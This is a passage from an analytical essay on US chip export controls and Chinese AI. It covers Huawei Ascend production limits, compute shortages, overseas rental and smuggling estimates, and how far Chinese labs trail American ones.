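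The 910C contained two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, each about 665 square millimetres in area. Many of these dies reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that also makes Nvidia's chips. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and uses dies of about 400 square millimetres. If defects land at random with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* without defects is roughly e^(−*DA*). At an assumed 0.3 defects per square centimetre, only 14% of the larger dies would have no defects, compared with 30% of the smaller ones.

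SMIC's yields on this generation of chips are poor, according to SemiAnalysis. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found that Huawei sorts both dies and memory by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies, which explains the confusing number of variants of the 950. Nvidia sorts only the dies.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter limit. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign HBM that Epoch expects to run out in 2026, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce its own in volume. Huawei therefore split the 950 in two. The 950PR probably uses slower, more plentiful memory and handles prompts, where that matters less. The 950DT gets the scarce HBM. Epoch's median estimates for 2026 are:

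| Chip | Memory speed | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 3.2 TB/s | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 TB/s | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 950DT | 4.0 TB/s | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for the rest |

These 1.5 million chips provide about as much compute as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute. Epoch expects the figure to stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

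Software is the limit that Huawei has the best chance of removing. Programmers control Nvidia chips through CUDA, which has been refined for nearly two decades, and Ascends through Huawei's CANN, which Epoch considers years behind. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They wrote this in October, three weeks after DeepSeek released programming tools it had developed with Huawei, as reported in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). Both views may be right, because DeepSeek has engineers who can write low-level code for chips that are hard to program, and most companies don't.

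### Bigger clusters and a protected market

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends with fast optical connections, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72 GPUs. The next version, planned for late 2026, links 8,192. Linking more chips suits mixture-of-experts models because each chip needs to hold fewer experts.

But at that size, Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. The 1 TB/s per chip it advertises is how fast a chip can send data onto the network, and congestion may slow data bound for a distant chip. Larger clusters also don't increase the total number of chips, so they help one lab with a big job more than they help China as a whole.

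The other argument is that Huawei has a protected home market, because US export controls and Beijing's resistance to Nvidia purchases push Chinese labs towards Ascend. Their engineers find bugs and bottlenecks, Huawei fixes them, and the next lab has an easier time. Epoch takes this "flywheel" seriously but thinks it has barely started, because Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can. Rhodium Group interprets Washington's H20 licences partly as an attempt to stop Huawei from having the market to itself.

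The flywheel argument is convincing for software, and DeepSeek's progress from the R2 failure to serving live traffic on the 950 fits it well. The argument is weaker for hardware, because Huawei has enough customers but too little memory and too few working dies. Huawei is setting up its own chip factories, which SemiAnalysis expects to raise Chinese output substantially. It has also brought the 950's successor, the 960DT, forward by nine months to early 2027, according to Lockwood, who tracks the Ascend roadmap. Even so, Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in peak speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times in 2027.

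## Do the controls slow Chinese AI or make it more efficient?

The controls probably do both, but the slowing matters more. The chip shortage has pushed Chinese labs to save compute, but American labs can use most of the same methods on far more chips. The best Chinese models are roughly six to eighteen months behind the best American ones. Nobody knows how much of that gap comes from the controls, because Chinese labs also have much less money.

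### Peng's argument and the two views he quotes

Peng argues that limits on hardware force labs such as DeepSeek to find better algorithms, model designs and training methods. He cites Lee Kai-fu, who said in August 2024 that 01.AI focused on efficient infrastructure because it didn't have many GPUs.

Peng didn't think a good model gave its maker a lasting advantage. Many people already preferred Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to OpenAI's models for coding, and Runway and Kuaishou had matched OpenAI's video model Sora within ten months. So a Chinese model at the level of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, didn't surprise him. But he thought China's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first would stay small as long as the controls remained in place.

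He doesn't explain why, if rivals can match models so easily. The reason is probably that matching a model takes less compute than building it first, because a follower can skip many of the experiments that failed for the leader.

Peng also quotes two analysts who disagree about whether the controls were failing. Kevin Xu of Interconnect thought they were working and cited DeepSeek-V3 as evidence. V3 was very good, but Xu didn't consider it a frontier model like OpenAI's o3, and thought DeepSeek would have built one by then without the controls. Xu thought Washington wanted to slow China's progress and keep the best American technology from contributing to whatever progress China still made. Xu believed both were largely happening, despite plenty of loopholes.

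Paul Triolo, then at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, thought the answer depended on the goal of the controls. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, had talked about preventing China from training frontier models, and Triolo thought the controls were probably failing at that. If the goal was to stop China from reaching AGI first, he thought it was too early to tell.

Much of this disagreement is about what "frontier" means. If it means a fixed level, such as GPT-4's, the controls had failed by the time V3 came out, but if it means the level of the world's best models, they have mostly succeeded. Neither is a good target. Training gets cheaper every year, so a fixed level was bound to come within reach, and with a moving level, a one-month lag and a two-year lag count as the same success.

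Keeping a lead is a more sensible goal, and the United States has one, but that doesn't prove the controls created it. American private investors put $258.9 billion into AI in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion from Chinese private investors, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported by Futurism. In testimony that Brookings published in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed both the controls and limited capital for the compute shortage at Chinese labs. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

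The controls have been least effective at denying China American technology. According to the 2026 estimates discussed below, around two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese companies comes from foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's. Some of those chips were bought legally, but most of that compute comes from smuggled chips and chips rented overseas.

### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) goes further than Peng and argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI. DeepSeek's engineers had to use their chips sparingly, which engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to do. Once China makes leading chips, it will have both efficient methods and plenty of hardware. That still looks distant because Huawei can make so few chips.

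Some of Peng's own examples count against scarcity as the cause, because they come from companies that US export controls didn't limit. Hugging Face's DistilBERT is 40% smaller than the Google language model it was based on and keeps 97% of its performance. Google's GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model, needed a third of GPT-3's energy.

DeepSeek was also saving money before the controls. Peng describes its Fire-Flyer 2 cluster, which used 10,000 A100s (the H100's predecessor) and performed comparably to Nvidia's own system at half the cost. He dates the cluster to 2024, but according to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, DeepSeek bought 10,000 A100s before the controls.

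Lin and Heim think V3's low cost mostly follows an old trend: for 12 years, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. But the trend explains only part of V3's savings. Over the five months between Llama 3.1 405B and V3, it would have cut compute by about a third, whereas V3 used a tenth as much as Llama. Most of that reduction came from the kind of sparse design that Google had already used in GLaM.

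They also argue that if less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. This is a good reply to Brookings but not to Peng. A shortage of chips can make a lab more efficient, but the lab can still fall behind because it can't run as many experiments or train as large a model.

The strongest evidence against Brookings is that efficient methods spread. Heim and Huang, in a guest post on ChinaTalk, describe two effects of a new method: an "access effect", which lets a small lab reach an existing level of capability with fewer chips, and a "performance effect", which lets a lab with many chips build something more powerful. If a method doubles what every chip can do, a lab with nine times the chips still has nine times the useful compute. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail while the leading American labs keep many of theirs private, so the exchange probably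 favours the Americans.

Heim and Huang add that a lab may need many chips to develop methods that use fewer. While developing its methods, DeepSeek had its A100s, a reported 50,000 H800s and access to rented chips. Even so, before V3, Liang Wenfeng thought Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as American ones for the same result, twice as much because of their models and twice again because they used data less efficiently. By that estimate, scarcity had not yet made Chinese labs more efficient than American ones.

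Liang later gave a fuller account of DeepSeek's motives when he spoke to investors for nearly four hours in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it, but an institutional investor in the company vouched for it to reporters, according to 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* Liang said that lower costs let DeepSeek train a bigger model on the same chips, which fits Peng's argument. But he also said that his staff wanted ordinary people to be able to afford the models, which they might have wanted even if chips were plentiful. In the translation by The Low Down (2026), he says American labs haven't developed the same skill at cutting costs because they don't have to.

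The transcript also allows a rough estimate of how much less compute DeepSeek needs. According to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek believes it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and gets comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. Part of that reduction comes from being late, since on RAND's trend, waiting 12 to 18 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 to 4.8. The remaining factor of about four to seven needs another explanation.

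Better engineering probably explains some of it, but learning from American models may also have helped. Peng noticed that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, and suspected that its training data included a lot of text written by ChatGPT. The comparison may also be unfair if it counts all of the companies' compute, since American labs have far more users to serve.

### How short of compute are Chinese labs?

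Peng had little evidence of a shortage in January 2025. He quoted Liang as saying that DeepSeek's problem was access to high-end chips, not money. The large ByteDance and Tencent orders he cited seem to count against a shortage, but they amounted to less computing power than the number of chips suggests. If each company's 230,000 chips were all H20s, each would have about as much arithmetic capacity as 34,000 H100s provide.

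The shortage became obvious in 2026, when AI agents began using tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task than chatbots. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) lists the effects as of April:

- Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level in January, then raised prices and refunded some customers.
- DeepSeek had an outage of nearly 12 hours in late March.
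- Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package, and the premium one often sold out.
- ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival to save chips.

Heim and Huang had predicted this kind of trouble. Serving users takes 60–80% of an AI company's compute, so they expected the controls to affect deployment more than any single training run. But the controls don't explain all the rationing. Demand for chips had outgrown supply worldwide, and in the same month Anthropic stopped its subscribers from using Claude through outside agent tools because they consumed too many tokens.

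Chips are also scarce for training. Liang told investors that a lack of compute kept DeepSeek from scaling up and accounted for every difference between Chinese and American labs, including the difference in talent. He later contradicted himself slightly by describing high-quality labelled data as a bottleneck that depends more on time than on chips or money.

He estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters per token, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. Training a model that big would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, not counting the chips needed for research. A GB300 has about as much compute as 2.5 H100s, so 50,000 of them are equivalent to about 125,000 H100s. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

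Liang also said DeepSeek couldn't afford such a model even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) it had just raised. That is a change from the remark Peng quotes. Money had become a limit as well, so lifting the controls wouldn't by itself give DeepSeek the compute of an American lab.

Few sites in China could handle a training run that size. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in the country. Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

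The gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between those two sites. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang says the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

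### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies get more compute from data centres abroad than from Chinese chips, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Its 2026 estimates, in H100-equivalents, are:

| Source of compute | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
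| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. About half of the total comes from smuggling and rental, which are the least certain figures.

SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate of smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, that would be equivalent to roughly 1.1 million H100s. This is more than twice ChinaTalk's median but within its range, and SemiAnalysis's estimate is newer and covers more of 2026.

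Chinese labs can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A training run needs fast links between the chips, which sit together in Malaysia or elsewhere, so a slow connection to Beijing hardly matters. Semafor reports that Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers while developing Kimi K3 and was looking for more Nvidia chips for its next model.

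Overseas rental also explains much of the calm at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin thought that scarcity was now "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Practitioners there told him that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in other countries. The labs also had to spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese hardware.

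Graylin concluded that the controls were "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". They put a real burden on Chinese companies but also gave them a reason to build workarounds that would outlast the controls. Triolo expected Chinese developers to get more access to Nvidia chips abroad.

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres makes Triolo's forecast doubtful. Weeks earlier, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that China's rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Nanos and colleagues now cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. If Chinese labs lose most of their rented compute, they will find scarcity much harder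 to manage.

### Has China kept pace?

Peng's GPT-5 forecast came true, but it was a fairly safe one. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, before any Chinese lab had a comparable model. DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and said it performed at GPT-5's level. By that account, the lag was just under four months.

"GPT-5-level" had no definition when Peng wrote, because GPT-5 didn't exist. If it had meant the level of the world's best model, he would have come close to being wrong almost immediately. DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to the Stanford report that Futurism cites.

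His broader forecast, that China would largely keep pace, is harder to judge because people measure the gap in different ways. In the same Stanford report, the top American model led by 2.7% on Chatbot Arena in March 2026. A percentage is a poor way to express that lead. At a score of about 1,500, it equals 40 points, which means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

Estimates in months suggest a more serious gap. Chan put it at several months or more in April 2026, and Liang at 12 to 18 months in May. Wang's estimate in November was six to nine months. Liang's estimate is the largest, but he was comparing his own company, DeepSeek, with the American leaders, and it may not have had China's best model. Heim and Huang point out that all these estimates may be too low if American labs keep their strongest models private.

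"Keep pace" is fair if it means staying within about a year. It is less clear that China is still holding its position. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months as Washington and the American labs act against smuggling, overseas rental and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). That is one commentator's estimate, and the November rule is too recent to have affected any model already on sale.

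It is still unsettled who will reach AGI first, but Parrack gives a reason to think Peng's odds were about right. As AI does more of AI research, a lab with more chips can run more automated researchers and experiments at once, so it can progress faster. China could offset some of this advantage by pooling its chips while American labs compete with one another, but at the moment it spreads them across many companies. Liang complained to investors that far too many Chinese companies were building foundation models, while the United States had perhaps three.
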